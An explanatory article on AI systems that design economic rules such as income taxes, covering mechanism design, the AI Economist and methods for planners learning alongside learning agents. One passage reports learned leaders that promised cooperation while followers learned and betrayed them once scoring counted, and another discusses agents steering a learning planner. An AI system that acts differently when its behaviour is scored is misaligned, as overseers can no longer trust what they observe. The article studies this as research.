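# AI systems that design economic policy and institutions for people

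## Economic rules, planners and the people who respond to them

AI systems that design economic policy use machine learning to choose the rules under which people earn, pay and share. A rule may be an income tax schedule, a formula for dividing a common fund, a cap on what each user may take from a fishery, or the interest rate a central bank sets. In most work so far, the people are simulated, at least while the system learns. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) named the field after mechanism design, the branch of economics it extends, and the deep neural networks it uses. They judged most of the work to be at the proof-of-concept stage.

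### A tax changes how much people work

Such rules are hard to design because people respond to them. Suppose a worker earns 18 an hour and works 40 hours a week when she is untaxed. A government that assumed her hours were fixed would expect to collect 180 a week from a 25 per cent tax, 360 at 50 per cent and 540 at 75 per cent. But if her hours fall in proportion to the share of her pay that she keeps, she works 30 hours at 25 per cent and pays 135. At 50 per cent she works 20 hours and pays 180, half the forecast. At 75 per cent she works 10 hours and pays 135, the same as at 25 per cent.

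Her response is stronger than most that economists have measured. They express it as an elasticity, the percentage change in work when take-home pay per hour changes by one per cent, and hers is 1. Economists had an unusual test in Iceland, which left all labour income earned in 1987 untaxed when it changed its system of tax collection. Zoega, Bianchi and Gudmundsson, in *Iceland's Natural Experiment in Supply-Side Economics*, found that total labour supply that year was 6.7 per cent above the average of the years on either side. Sigurdsson (2025), in *Labor Supply Responses and Adjustment Frictions*, used records of the whole population and estimated an elasticity of 0.4 for how much employed people worked and 0.09 for whether people worked at all.

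Swiss cantons made a similar change that left two years of income untaxed. The elasticity of wage earnings there was only 0.025, according to *Intertemporal Labor Supply Substitution*. For the self-employed it was around 0.25, most likely because they shifted income into the untaxed years to avoid tax. A designer who applied the Icelandic figure to Switzerland would overstate the response of ordinary employees roughly sixteenfold. Both episodes measure how people respond to a brief tax holiday, which is a poor guide to how they would respond to a permanent change.

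### The planner cannot see skill

In economics, the planner, or social planner, is the actor that sets the rule for everyone else. Economists judge the planner by the outcome for the group. The rule is a mechanism that determines what people receive or pay based on what they do or report. An income tax, for example, sets a person's bill based on their income.

An auction is also a mechanism, and it illustrates the central difficulty simply. Each bidder knows what the object is worth to her, but the seller does not. As Tacchetti and colleagues explain, if the highest sealed bid wins at a price fixed beforehand, bidders have reason to exaggerate the object's value. If the winner pays her own bid, they have reason to understate it. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, a rational bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to her.

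In income taxation, the private information is each person's skill. Two people may earn the same income even though one is more skilled and the other works harder. A tax on skill would not reduce the reward for extra work, because people would owe the same amount however long they worked, but tax offices cannot observe skill. Mirrlees (1971), in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, considered clues such as apparent IQ, degrees and address, and concluded that income was the natural indicator of what a person could earn. But an income tax that removed all differences in income would also remove any financial reason to do unpleasant work, so the best schedule has to leave some inequality.

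Mirrlees later described such problems as "optimization subject to maximization constraints" (quoted in VoxEU's *Principles of tax design, public policy and beyond*). The planner picks the best rule it can, knowing that everyone will then pick what is best for themselves. Economists still use this set-up. In *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025) use it to study when a government should also interfere with the prices of goods. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained the planner in the best-known AI system to set tax rates in a simulated economy. Its inputs include market prices and what each agent owns but, as in Mirrlees's problem, not any agent's skill.

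### Two ways to score an outcome

To choose between rules, the planner needs a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's outcomes into one number. Zheng and colleagues used two such functions.

One objective is a weighted sum of people's utilities, where a person's utility is the value of their money minus the burden of their work. Zheng and colleagues weight each person in inverse proportion to their income before tax, so someone who earns a third as much as another person counts three times as much.

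The other is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the sum of all incomes. Equality comes from the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all have the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. For $N$ people with incomes $C_1, \dots, C_N$:

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |C_i - C_j|}{2N \sum_i C_i}, \qquad \text{equality} = 1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}$$

The factor $N/(N-1)$ makes equality exactly 0 when one person has everything, however small the group.

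The example can be extended to three people who would earn 120, 360 and 720 a week untaxed. The worker above is the one on 720, and the other two respond to tax as she did. The two options are no tax and a 50 per cent tax whose proceeds are shared equally among the three. Under the tax, each works half the hours, so they earn 60, 180 and 360 before tax, pay 300 in total and get back 100 each.

The cost of work to the worker can be measured in money. If the cost of each additional hour rises steadily from zero, and people stop when the next hour would cost them more than it pays, the total cost of an untaxed week is half of that week's pay. Working half the hours costs a quarter as much.

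| | Money, no tax | Cost of work | Utility | Money, 50% tax | Cost of work | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earner | 120 | 60 | 60 | 130 | 15 | 115 |
| Middle earner | 360 | 180 | 180 | 190 | 45 | 145 |
| High earner | 720 | 360 | 360 | 280 | 90 | 190 |
| Total money | 1,200 | | | 600 | | |

The inverse-income weights are 6, 2 and 1. The tax does better on the weighted average of utilities, which is (6 × 60 + 2 × 180 + 360) / 9 = 120 without it and (6 × 115 + 2 × 145 + 190) / 9 = 130 with it. But it does worse on equality times productivity, which falls from 0.5 × 1,200 = 600 to 0.75 × 600 = 450.

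Equality times productivity scores the more unequal outcome higher because, for three people, it equals twice the lowest income plus the middle one. This leaves out the high earner's income and the time everyone spends working. The tax raises the low earner's income by 10 and lowers the middle earner's by 170, so the score falls by 150. The weighted sum does count work, and in it the low earner gains 55, of which 45 comes from work she no longer has to do.

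Zheng and colleagues found the same reversal in their simulations. A tax schedule taken from economic theory always scored higher than a stylised version of the US federal income tax on weighted utility, but often scored lower on equality times productivity. Computing can't determine which measure is right, and whoever chooses one has already decided a good part of the policy.

### Why designers turned to trial and error

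Reinforcement learning trains a program, usually a neural network, by trial and error. The program receives a description of its situation, outputs an action and gets a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This cycle repeats, often many millions of times. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting way of choosing actions a "policy", but "strategy" is less confusing here because governments have policies too. For a tax planner, the action is a set of tax rates and the reward is the change in social welfare. As Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, the method needs a simulator in which the program can act, but not the equations that govern the simulator.

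The equations of optimal taxation soon become unmanageable. Mirrlees got his results by leaving out saving, migration and differences in taste. He also assumed that people decide how much to work by rational calculation, and conceded that this might be seriously unrealistic, especially at high incomes. Models that follow people over several periods are even harder to solve. Zheng and colleagues note that concrete results exist only for two-step economies, and that these models have no trade between people. Auction theory has the same problem. Tacchetti and colleagues report that the single-item case is solved, but the case of two bidders and two items is only partially solved.

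A government also cannot easily run experiments, because varying a whole population's tax rates to see what happens is expensive and ethically awkward. The Icelandic and Swiss tax holidays happened only because those countries were changing how they collected tax.

Economists had long used computer simulations to get round both problems. In an agent-based model, the programmer creates many artificial households and firms, specifies how each behaves, and lets them interact. The weakness is that this behaviour stays fixed when policy changes. A household programmed to save a tenth of its income does so under any tax, including a tax on savings. Tilbury (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Economic Policy*, asked why governments had made so little use of these models and found four obstacles in the literature: they need a great deal of computing, their builders invent the agents' behaviour,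 their results are hard to interpret, and two runs from the same starting point can end differently. He concluded that reinforcement learning can help with the invented behaviour but not the other three obstacles, and that it requires even more computing.

More recently, Rawat similarly judged that the method is brittle and can settle on a poor strategy without any sign that it has. Older exact methods generally do as well or better on the problems they can solve. The case for a learned rule is therefore strongest in economies too complicated for anyone to work out the right answer, where a wrong answer is also hardest to notice.

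### Who the simulated people are

A planner trained in simulation finds the rule that works best on its simulated population. Researchers have built these populations in four ways, and this is the biggest difference between the cases.

Zheng and colleagues modelled workers as reinforcement learners that try to maximise their own utility. The workers learn while the planner learns, which makes training unstable, but they can work out a response to a tax that no country has ever levied. In Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), the journal version of *The AI Economist*, they learned to shift income between years to lower their tax, though nobody had programmed them to. However, training pushes these agents towards a rationality that people lack. Agents that are still learning may behave more like people. Rawat describes a 2025 model by Kaplowitz in which artificial households that learn from their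 own experience continue to spend less after a period of unemployment ends, as real households do.

Behavioural clones are neural networks trained to imitate the choices of volunteers playing an economic game. Researchers tune the rule they are designing on these clones, which cost almost nothing to run and reproduce human habits that a utility-maximiser would lack. But the volunteers were playing under some earlier rule. Tacchetti and colleagues note that designers need good models of people to find a good mechanism, but also need the mechanism to learn how people behave under it. Imitation also fails when a whole group shifts suddenly from one pattern of behaviour to another. Their example is the telephone, which people rushed to adopt once enough others had one.

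Studies of interest rate policy often don't model individual people. They represent the population as a set of fitted equations that link inflation, output and the interest rate. Rawat describes how Hinterlang and Taenzer estimated such equations from US data for 1987 to 2007 and then used them to train an artificial central bank. The equations stay fixed while the central bank learns. This makes training far more stable, but the results depend on the assumption that the old relationships still hold under the new rule.

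The newest simulated populations consist of language models. The researcher gives a model a written description of a person, including age, occupation and income, and asks what that person would do. The researcher doesn't have to specify a utility function or recruit volunteers. But the answers may not match what such people do when their own money is at stake, and fluent answers can make a mismatch easy to miss.

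The Lucas critique holds that relationships estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. In the standard example, economists inferred from past data that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, but this trade-off did not hold once people came to expect the inflation. Fitted equations are the most clearly vulnerable to this problem. Zheng and colleagues claimed that their system avoids it because its agents adapt to each new tax, but that claim is still disputed.

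### Designing, adopting and administering a rule

Finding the rule that scores best is only the design step. Somebody with the authority must then adopt it, as when a parliament passes a tax or a central bank's committee votes to follow a formula. After that, somebody must administer it, which for a tax means finding out what people earned, sending the bills and hearing the appeals.

An AI system can do any one of these jobs without the others. Clerks could administer a tax table that a neural network designed, and software could apply a law that legislators drafted. The objections depend on the job. A mistake in administration harms the people whose cases were wrongly decided, and they can appeal, but a mistake in design affects everyone under the rule, including those whom the tax office treated exactly as the law required.

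Nearly all the research so far is about design, and it makes the other two jobs look easier than they are. Mirrlees assumed that running the optimal tax would cost next to nothing. In the simulation by Zheng and colleagues, the agents can time their income but cannot hide it, so the planner collects all the tax due. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their results were not ready to use as real policy.

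The line between designing a policy and adopting it can also blur. Zheng and colleagues trained a network that sets new tax rates at the start of each simulated tax year, based on the state of the economy. A legislature could debate and vote on one year's schedule from such a network, as it would with any other tax bill. If it adopted the network itself, it would be approving in a single vote every schedule the network might later produce, without having seen any of them.

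## How a planner learns when the people it governs are learning too

In simulations such as the AI Economist, the planner learns how to tax people while the taxpayers are themselves learning. Researchers call this a two-level, or bilevel, problem because the best tax rule depends on how taxpayers respond, and taxpayers learn how to respond to the rule they are given.

### The planner's problem, with one worker

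Let $\phi$ stand for the numbers that define the rule, such as a set of tax rates, and $\theta_i$ for the strategy of agent $i$. Social welfare is $W$, and $U_i$ is what agent $i$ gets out of the arrangement. The planner's problem is

$$\max_{\phi}\; W(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_i^*(\phi)\in\arg\max_{\theta_i}\, U_i(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}^*(\phi),\phi)\ \text{ for every agent } i$$

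where $\theta_{-i}$ means everyone else's strategies. The constraint requires each strategy to be a best response: given the rule and what the others do, no other strategy would leave that agent better off. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist who described it in 1934. A leader commits to a strategy first, and the followers respond.

A planner that improves its rule in small steps needs to know how welfare changes with the rule:

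$$\frac{dW}{d\phi}=\frac{\partial W}{\partial\phi}+\left(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial W}{\partial\theta}$$

The first term is the direct effect, which is what the change would do if nobody altered their behaviour. The second is the effect through behaviour, and the hard part is $d\theta^*/d\phi$, the change in people's best responses. For a single agent it follows from the fact that, at a best response, a small change of strategy gains nothing, so $\partial U/\partial\theta=0$. That must still be true after the rule has moved a little. Differentiating the condition gives

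$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial\theta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}$$

Mathematicians call this the implicit-function expression. With several agents, all of their conditions must hold at the same time, and the matrix in brackets must also include how each agent's incentives depend on what the others do.

Suppose a worker earns a wage of 10 and chooses how much labour $l$ to supply. The tax takes a share $t$ of her pay, so she maximises $(1-t)\cdot 10\,l-l^2/2$, which is her pay after tax minus the disutility of working. Her best response is $l=10(1-t)$, so, like the worker in the earlier example, she works in proportion to the share of her pay that she keeps. Suppose also that the planner cares only about revenue, which is $10\,t\,l$. At a tax of 20 per cent she supplies 8 and the planner collects 16. If the planner assumed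 she would always supply 8, it would expect a tax of 100 per cent to raise 80, but she would stop working and it would collect nothing. With her response included, revenue is $100\,t(1-t)$, which reaches its maximum of 25 at a tax of 50 per cent.

The formulas give the same answer. The second derivative of her payoff with respect to labour is −1 and the cross-derivative with the tax is −10, so $dl/dt=-10$. At a tax of 20 per cent, the direct effect on revenue is $10\,l=80$ and the effect through her change in labour is $10\,t\times(-10)=-20$. The total is 60, so the planner should raise the tax. At 50 per cent, the two effects are 50 and −50, which cancel, so the planner should stop.

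Nobody can do this as neatly for a simulated economy. For a strategy stored in a neural network with a million weights, the matrix would have a trillion entries, and the expression only works if that matrix has an inverse. Practical methods therefore use other ways to estimate the effect through behaviour.

### What happens if both sides simply learn

The simplest scheme is to let the planner and the worker learn together, each treating the other as fixed. The planner then accounts only for the direct effect of the tax, $10\,l$, which is positive as long as the worker works at all. In the table below, the planner raises the tax by one percentage point for each unit of labour it observes, and the worker gives her best response every time.

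| Round | Tax rate | Labour | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 28% | 7.2 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 53% | 4.7 | 24.9 |
| 10 | 72% | 2.8 | 20.1 |
| 20 | 90% | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| 40 | 99% | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Revenue peaks around the fifth round, but nothing in the process makes the planner stop there. It ends with a tax of 100 per cent and the worker doing no work. Smaller steps would only delay this, because it isn't caused by the planner moving too fast for the worker to keep up.

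In *Oracles & Followers* (2022), Gerstgrasser and Parkes proved that reinforcement learning by a leader can fail when followers best-respond immediately. Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues isolated the cause with a small game in *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022, expanded 2026). The leader plays 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise plays 0. A follower sees this move and copies it. The leader then moves again with the same probability, and receives twice the follower's number minus its own second number. The average payoff is $p$, so the leader should always play 1. They trained the leader in two ways, with 25 runs of each, starting from $p=0.5$. When the training algorithm credited the leader for the move the follower saw, $p$ rose to 0.989 on average. When it credited only the second move, where playing 1 only lowers the leader's payoff, $p$ fell to 0.011.

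Simultaneous learning is more feasible if agents take the current rule as an input. A worker who has already learned what to do at many tax rates will respond to a new one within the same round, so the planner's reward reflects that response. The agents in the AI Economist observe the current tax, but Zheng and colleagues still had to phase taxes in gradually to keep training stable.

### Waiting for people to adjust

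Another solution is to nest one learning process inside the other. The planner fixes a rate, lets the worker learn until she stops improving, records the revenue and only then tries a different rate. Revenue would be 16 at 20 per cent and 16.59 at 21 per cent, which implies a gradient of 59, close to the true 60. The planner needs no information about how the worker learns.

The planner does need to wait long enough for the worker to adjust before it judges a tax rate. Suppose she closes only a tenth of the gap between her current labour and her best response in each round, and the planner raises the tax from 20 to 80 per cent. Five rounds later she still supplies 5.5 units of labour, so the planner collects 44 in tax. If it judged the rate then, it would conclude that 80 per cent is far better than the true optimum, although that rate raises only 16 in the long run.

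*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) shows how much computation it takes to wait for participants to learn before each change to the mechanism. The participants start from random strategies and take a fixed number of learning steps against an unchanging mechanism. The training algorithm then adjusts the mechanism, and the participants start again. For games with two players and two possible moves, the researchers used 10,000 adjustments with 50 learning steps in each, or half a million steps for one mechanism. This version also requires the planner to differentiate through everything the participants did. A planner that can't do that has to test many slightly altered copies of the mechanism and move towards the ones that did well. The researchers used 256 copies, which brings the total to 128 million steps.

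In eleven of the twelve games, the trained mechanism did about as well as the best standard strategy. It did clearly better in the twelfth, the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Balaguer and colleagues also tested a mechanism on people, in a game where four players with unequal endowments pay into a fund, the fund grows by 60 per cent and the mechanism shares it out. Across 236 groups, it produced more total welfare than formulas taken from economics, as it had in simulation. Dropouts weaken this evidence. The software made random choices for players who left, and these made up 39 per cent of all responses. Balaguer and colleagues excluded those choices from the analysis, but the remaining players had been reacting to them.

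The Good Shepherd also rewards its mechanism for welfare over the whole period of learning, rather than only for where the participants end up. Gerstgrasser and Parkes point out that this changes the problem, because a Stackelberg equilibrium is guaranteed only if followers reach their best response to each rule the leader tries, and the leader is scored on play against that response. The Good Shepherd fails the second condition because its score includes play while participants are still learning. The AI Economist fails the first, since its agents are still learning when the tax changes. Either method may find a good rule, but neither is guaranteed to.

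A planner's best choice can depend on whether it counts what happens while people are still learning. In one game that Gerstgrasser and colleagues use, two players each choose A or B and want to match. The leader earns 2 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B. The follower earns 2 if both choose B but only 0.001 if both choose A, so it learns to follow the leader to A very slowly. In one version, the leader loses 5 whenever the two fail to match. A leader that looks only at the final outcome should commit to A, while one that also counts its losses as the follower learns may prefer B. Gerstgrasser and colleagues treat the final outcome as the proper objective, but accept that the learning period may count when the followers are human. It surely should count for a tax, since people have to live through the years in which they adjust to it.

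### Calculating the agents' next step

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, replaced the waiting with a calculation. Their planner hands out rewards and fines to two agents in a game. It works out the next step that each agent's learning algorithm will take, and sets the payments so that the group does as well as possible after that step. Let $V_i$ be what agent $i$ earns from the game, $V_i^p$ what it gets from the planner and $V$ the sum of everyone's earnings from the game. If each agent moves its strategy by $\eta_i\nabla_{\theta_i}(V_i+V_i^p)$, where $\eta_i$ is the size of its steps, the planner's gradient is approximately

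$$\sum_i \eta_i\left(\nabla_{\phi}\nabla_{\theta_i}V_i^{p}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_i}V$$

The bracketed term is how the payments change an agent's next step, and the last factor is how much that step helps the group. The payments have no direct effect on $V$ because $V$ excludes them.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents ended with a 0.004 per cent chance of both cooperating without the planner and a 98.7 per cent chance with it. The planner began by paying for cooperation. Once cooperation was common, it became cheaper to fine the occasional defector, and the payments fell towards zero. These results relied on exact gradients, however. When the planner had to estimate the gradients from observed play, mutual cooperation reached only 61 per cent, with wide variation between runs, and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31.

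For a tax, looking one step ahead has another drawback. If the worker closes a tenth of the gap in each round, the planner accounts for only a tenth of her eventual response. It then settles at a tax of 91 per cent and collects about 8. If it looks ten steps ahead, it settles at 61 per cent and collects 24, and with fifty steps it reaches 50 per cent. Baumann and colleagues did not have this problem because their planner's actions affected its objective only through behaviour, so underestimating the response just made it learn more slowly.

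Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to agents with neural networks. The agents play, update their strategies and play again. The planner then traces how its incentives in the first round changed the updates, and how those changes affected welfare in the second. They tested this on a game called Escape Room, in which an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only if enough others give up their own chance and lose 1 each to pull a lever. With five agents, two of whom have to pull, the best possible total is just under 26 after the planner has paid the two slightly more than they lose by pulling. Their planner found this solution. An ordinary reinforcement learner acting as the planner succeeded in one run out of eight, and that run used the random seed on which Yang and colleagues had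 tuned the settings. An ordinary learner fails because the payments reduce its reward immediately, while the benefit arrives only after the agents have learned, many rounds later.

They also tried the method on a smaller version of the AI Economist's simulated economy, with equality times productivity as the goal. Over four runs, it achieved higher welfare than both the US federal tax schedule and their own reconstruction of the AI Economist. When they first trained the agents without any tax, one of the four runs collapsed partway through.

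In one run that Yang and colleagues followed closely, the planner made the mistake in the worker example and then corrected it. By episode 1,300, it had taxed skilled agents so heavily that incomes after redistribution were almost equal. Measured welfare was at a peak, but the agents had not yet cut back their work. When they did, productivity fell to its lowest point, around episode 8,900, and the planner then lowered its rates until output recovered. The researchers explain that redistribution raises equality at once, but taxes take time to reduce output. In all their experiments, the planner looked ahead by a single update.

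Both methods assume that the planner can read the agents' internal parameters, which is reasonable in a simulation but impossible for a tax office. Baumann and colleagues suggest inferring the parameters from the agents' behaviour, and Yang and colleagues suggest training behavioural clones to stand in for the agents, but neither group tested its suggestion.

### Making the agents' learning part of the planner's world

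Gerstgrasser and colleagues, extending earlier work by Brero and others, found a way to keep the planner's learning algorithm ordinary by changing what counts as an episode. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard description of a single learner that sees only part of its surroundings. In the Stackelberg version, those surroundings include the followers' learning.

In the worker example, an episode would start with the worker trying out different amounts of labour. The planner responds to each attempt with its tax rate but receives no revenue. When she has finished learning, she works one more round, and the planner receives the revenue from it. The training algorithm then credits that revenue to all of the planner's responses, including those it gave while she was learning. A rate of 90 per cent raises 9 and a rate of 50 per cent raises 25, so the planner learns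 to choose 50 per cent. This method doesn't require differentiating her learning process or knowing its internal workings.

The method requires that the planner not know whether the worker is still learning or the revenue now counts, because it could then offer one rule and apply another. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared leaders with and without this knowledge in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Leaders who could tell the phases apart promised cooperation while the follower was learning and betrayed it when the score counted. They lost nothing per round, while leaders who could not tell lost 0.8. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that, with the restriction in place, the best solution to the planner's learning problem is also the best rule to commit to, given how the followers learn.

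Their most economic test concerns an online shop. Two sellers set prices with simple learning algorithms, which can learn to keep prices high without any agreement. The platform decides which sellers to display at each pair of prices, and tries to maximise consumer surplus, the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay. It does not know whether the sellers' costs are low or high. Across 25 training runs, the platform's learned rules averaged 0.697, 8.4 per cent better than the best fixed price cap, but five runs did worse than the cap. A simple rule that mostly displays the cheaper seller, within upper and lower limits, scored higher than the learned average, at 0.736.

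The best learned rules reached 0.755, and the researchers examined one of them to see why. It led to the same prices as the simple rule whenever the sellers learned as intended. But under the simple rule, sellers with low costs got stuck at higher prices in 5 of 25 trials, which never happened under the learned rule. The two rules treated sellers differently only when their prices were unequal, as they often are while sellers are experimenting. The planner had adapted its rule to how one particular learning algorithm behaves. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether the advantage would hold with another.

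In each training run, the sellers had to learn their responses 20,000 times. To reduce this computation, Gerstgrasser and Parkes proposed training a follower once on many different rules, so that it can respond to a new rule after seeing a few samples of it. The worker, for example, would learn the whole function $l=10(1-t)$ in advance, and that function would stay fixed while the planner searches. In the 2026 version of *Stackelberg POMDP*, this method made it possible to train two players of the video game *Space Invaders* who trade ammunition. The average price was 0.66 when the seller committed first and 0.24 when the buyer did, and the seller's payoff was nearly three times as high in the first case. So far the method works only with a single follower, and the quality of that follower's responses is limited by the range of rules it trained on.

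### What the proofs require

Several recent papers go further and prove that training converges. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, Thoma and colleagues (2024) study a planner that adjusts the rewards or conditions facing one or more followers, in a setting that varies from case to case. They estimate the planner's full gradient from the followers' observed behaviour and prove that the process converges to a stationary point, where no small change to the rule helps. The proof assumes that followers receive a bonus for keeping their choices somewhat random, which makes their responses vary smoothly with the rule. It also requires the followers to be close enough to their best response, and the planner to know how its rule alters the environment.

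A stationary point may not be the best rule available. Frankel and colleagues (2025) have a result for finding the best rule overall, even when followers keep learning while the leader changes its rule. But it requires the leader's payoff, once followers' responses are taken into account, to have a single optimum. The followers' learning must also reliably lead them towards a single outcome. The worker example meets both conditions, but there is little reason to expect a tax schedule with seven brackets to meet them in an economy where people trade. For reinforcement learning with large networks, Rawat reports no general guarantee of convergence. Zeng and colleagues (2025) have a guarantee similar to Frankel's for an infinite population of identical followers, an approach that macroeconomic planners have taken up.

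Nearly all this work also assumes that the planner will stick to its rule. Ivanov and colleagues (2024) study contracts in which a principal makes only the promises it would still want to keep when the time comes. Such a principal can end up with less than one that can bind itself. Governments often can't bind themselves either. A government can promise low taxes on factories, but once investors have built them it has a reason to raise the rate, and investors know this.

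### One rule with several outcomes

All the formulas so far assume there is only one response to a rule. With several agents there may be many, because each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. In Tacchetti and colleagues' fishing example, under the same rules, everyone may hold back or everyone may overfish, in either case because the others do.

Baumann and colleagues produced this situation unintentionally. In their Stag Hunt game, cooperating gives the highest payoff if the other player also cooperates and the lowest if the other does not. Agents that never had a planner ended up not cooperating, with total welfare of 2.00. Agents that learned with a planner for 4,000 episodes and then played another 4,000 without it kept cooperating and reached 5.99, even though both groups by then faced the same payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation is not an equilibrium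 without the planner, cooperation fell back below 1 per cent after the same sequence.

So a planner must decide which of a rule's outcomes to expect before it can score the rule. An optimistic planner assumes that the agents will settle on the equilibrium it likes best, and a pessimistic one assumes the worst. Pessimism seems right for a tax, but it makes the problem very hard to compute. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite a proof that the pessimistic problem is NP-hard even with only two agents who choose definite actions, which means that no known method can solve large cases in reasonable time. Thoma and colleagues (2026) instead select the equilibrium in which behaviour is most random.

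Learning methods usually let the simulation determine which outcome a rule leads to, and that depends on how the agents started and how they learn. Gerstgrasser and colleagues make this explicit in their theorem, which applies to whatever learning procedure the designer specifies, even if it doesn't involve an equilibrium. But a rule that leads simulated agents to the good outcome may lead real people to the bad one, even if they want the same things as the agents, because they start from different habits.

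### Agents who know that the planner is learning

These methods also assume that agents respond to the current rule and ignore their influence on the next one. The worker could do better by taking that influence into account. At a tax of 50 per cent, her payoff is 12.5. Suppose that while the planner is learning, the worker works normally at any rate up to 20 per cent and refuses to work above it. The planner would find that 20 per cent raises the most money and settle on that rate. Her payoff would rise to 32, and revenue would fall from 25 to 16.

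One taxpayer among millions cannot steer how a planner learns, but a large employer might be able to. Techniques for doing this already exist. Baumann and colleagues took their look-ahead calculation from a method called LOLA, in which agents use it to steer other agents' learning to their own advantage. Such agents could try to steer a learning planner in the same way. Baumann and colleagues note that agents may have reason to hide their inner workings from a planner, but none of the experiments described here includes agents that try to manipulate one.

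## The AI Economist: an income tax learned in a simulated economy

Researchers at the software company Salesforce and at Harvard University announced the AI Economist in April 2020 and published the final version in *Science Advances* in 2022. They compared its taxes mainly with those set by a well-known formula in economic theory. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues reported that the learned tax scored 16 per cent higher than the formula on equality multiplied by productivity. In 2022, after tuning the formula to perform as well as possible in the simulation, they reported a gain of 12 per cent.

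### An economy of wood, stone and houses

The simulated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, has either four agents on a 25-by-25 grid or ten agents on a 40-by-40 grid. Some squares produce wood or stone from time to time, and an agent collects a unit by stepping onto the square. An agent can use one unit of each to build a house, which earns it coins. Agents can't walk through water, one another or one another's houses.

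Each agent has a fixed building skill, which determines how many coins it gets for a house. In the 2020 version, the four agents earned 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. The coins come from outside the simulation, and the price of a house doesn't fall as agents build more.

Agents can also trade wood and stone for coins. An agent offers to buy or sell one unit at a whole-number price from 0 to 10 coins, and the offer expires after 50 steps if no agent accepts it. Through trial and error, the agents developed a division of labour that nobody had programmed. Agents with little building skill gather materials and sell them, while the most skilled agent buys materials and builds.

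Each agent's utility depends on its coins $C$ and all the labour $L$ it has done so far:

$$u=\frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}-L$$

The number $\eta$ sets how quickly extra coins lose their value as an agent gets richer. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues set it at 0.23. They counted moving or collecting as 0.21 units of labour, trading as 0.05 and building as 2.1. One more coin adds about 0.35 to the utility of an agent with 100 coins and 0.20 to that of an agent with 1,000. A house that pays 22.2 coins therefore adds about 4.5 to the utility of an agent with 1,000 coins, which is more than twice the effort of building it. If the agent kept only half the payment, the gain would be about 2.3, which is barely more than the effort of building and leaves almost nothing for the materials.

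### Seven tax rates a year

A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner chooses a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The bracket boundaries are fixed and copy those of the US federal income tax, with one coin for every 1,000 dollars, so the lowest bracket ends at 9.7 coins and the highest begins at 510.3. Each rate can be any multiple of 5 per cent from 0 to 100, which gives about 1.8 billion possible schedules. All agents face the same schedule, and at the end of the year they get the revenue back in equal shares.

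The planner sees market prices, open offers, and what each agent owns and earned the year before, but not agents' skill or effort. The 2020 planner also saw the map, but Zheng and colleagues later left the map out because it had made no difference in pilot runs.

A given tax rate discourages work less in this simulation than it would in a real country, because the revenue is shared equally among so few agents. With four agents, each gets back a quarter of the tax it pays, so at a rate of 50 per cent an agent keeps 62.5 per cent of the next coin it earns. With ten agents it would keep 55 per cent, and in a country of millions it would keep 50.

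### The Saez formula

The formula in the comparison dates from 2001 and is named after the economist Emmanuel Saez. It gives the best marginal tax rate at each level of income.

Suppose a government slightly raises the tax rate on a narrow slice of income around 100 coins. Everyone who earns more than that pays a little extra, but they keep as much of their next coin as before, so they have no new reason to work less. People whose income ends inside the slice keep less of their next coin, so they work less, and the government loses some of the tax it was collecting from them. At the best rate, the gain from the people above the slice equals the loss from the people in it.

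Let $f(z)$ be the density of people at income $z$, and $1-F(z)$ the share who earn more. $G(z)$ is how much the planner values a coin for those higher earners, compared with a coin divided equally among everyone. The elasticity $e(z)$ here measures the response of income rather than hours. If the marginal rate is $\tau$, then per unit of tax increase and unit of width, the gain is $(1-F)(1-G)$ and the loss is $f\,z\,e\,\tau/(1-\tau)$. Setting them equal gives

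$$\tau(z)=\frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)},\qquad a(z)=\frac{z\,f(z)}{1-F(z)}$$

The term $a(z)$ measures how many people earn income $z$ relative to the number who earn more. When it is large, a higher tax rate at $z$ discourages many people from working more and raises revenue from few, so the best rate is low.

The optimal tax rate depends heavily on the elasticity. Suppose that at some high income $G$ is 0.2 and $a$ is 1.5. An elasticity of 0.4 then gives a tax rate of 57 per cent, one of 0.87 gives 38 per cent and one of 3 gives 15 per cent. Tacchetti and colleagues note that in Saez's own work the optimal rate ranges from about 20 to 80 per cent, depending on his assumptions about elasticity.

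The formula also depends on the shape of the income distribution. In countries with a long tail of very high incomes, it usually gives rates that rise with income. In Gather-Trade-Build, it gives rates that mostly fall with income. Zheng and colleagues capped building skill, so nobody can earn far more than the top builder, which leaves hardly any higher earners to tax near the top.

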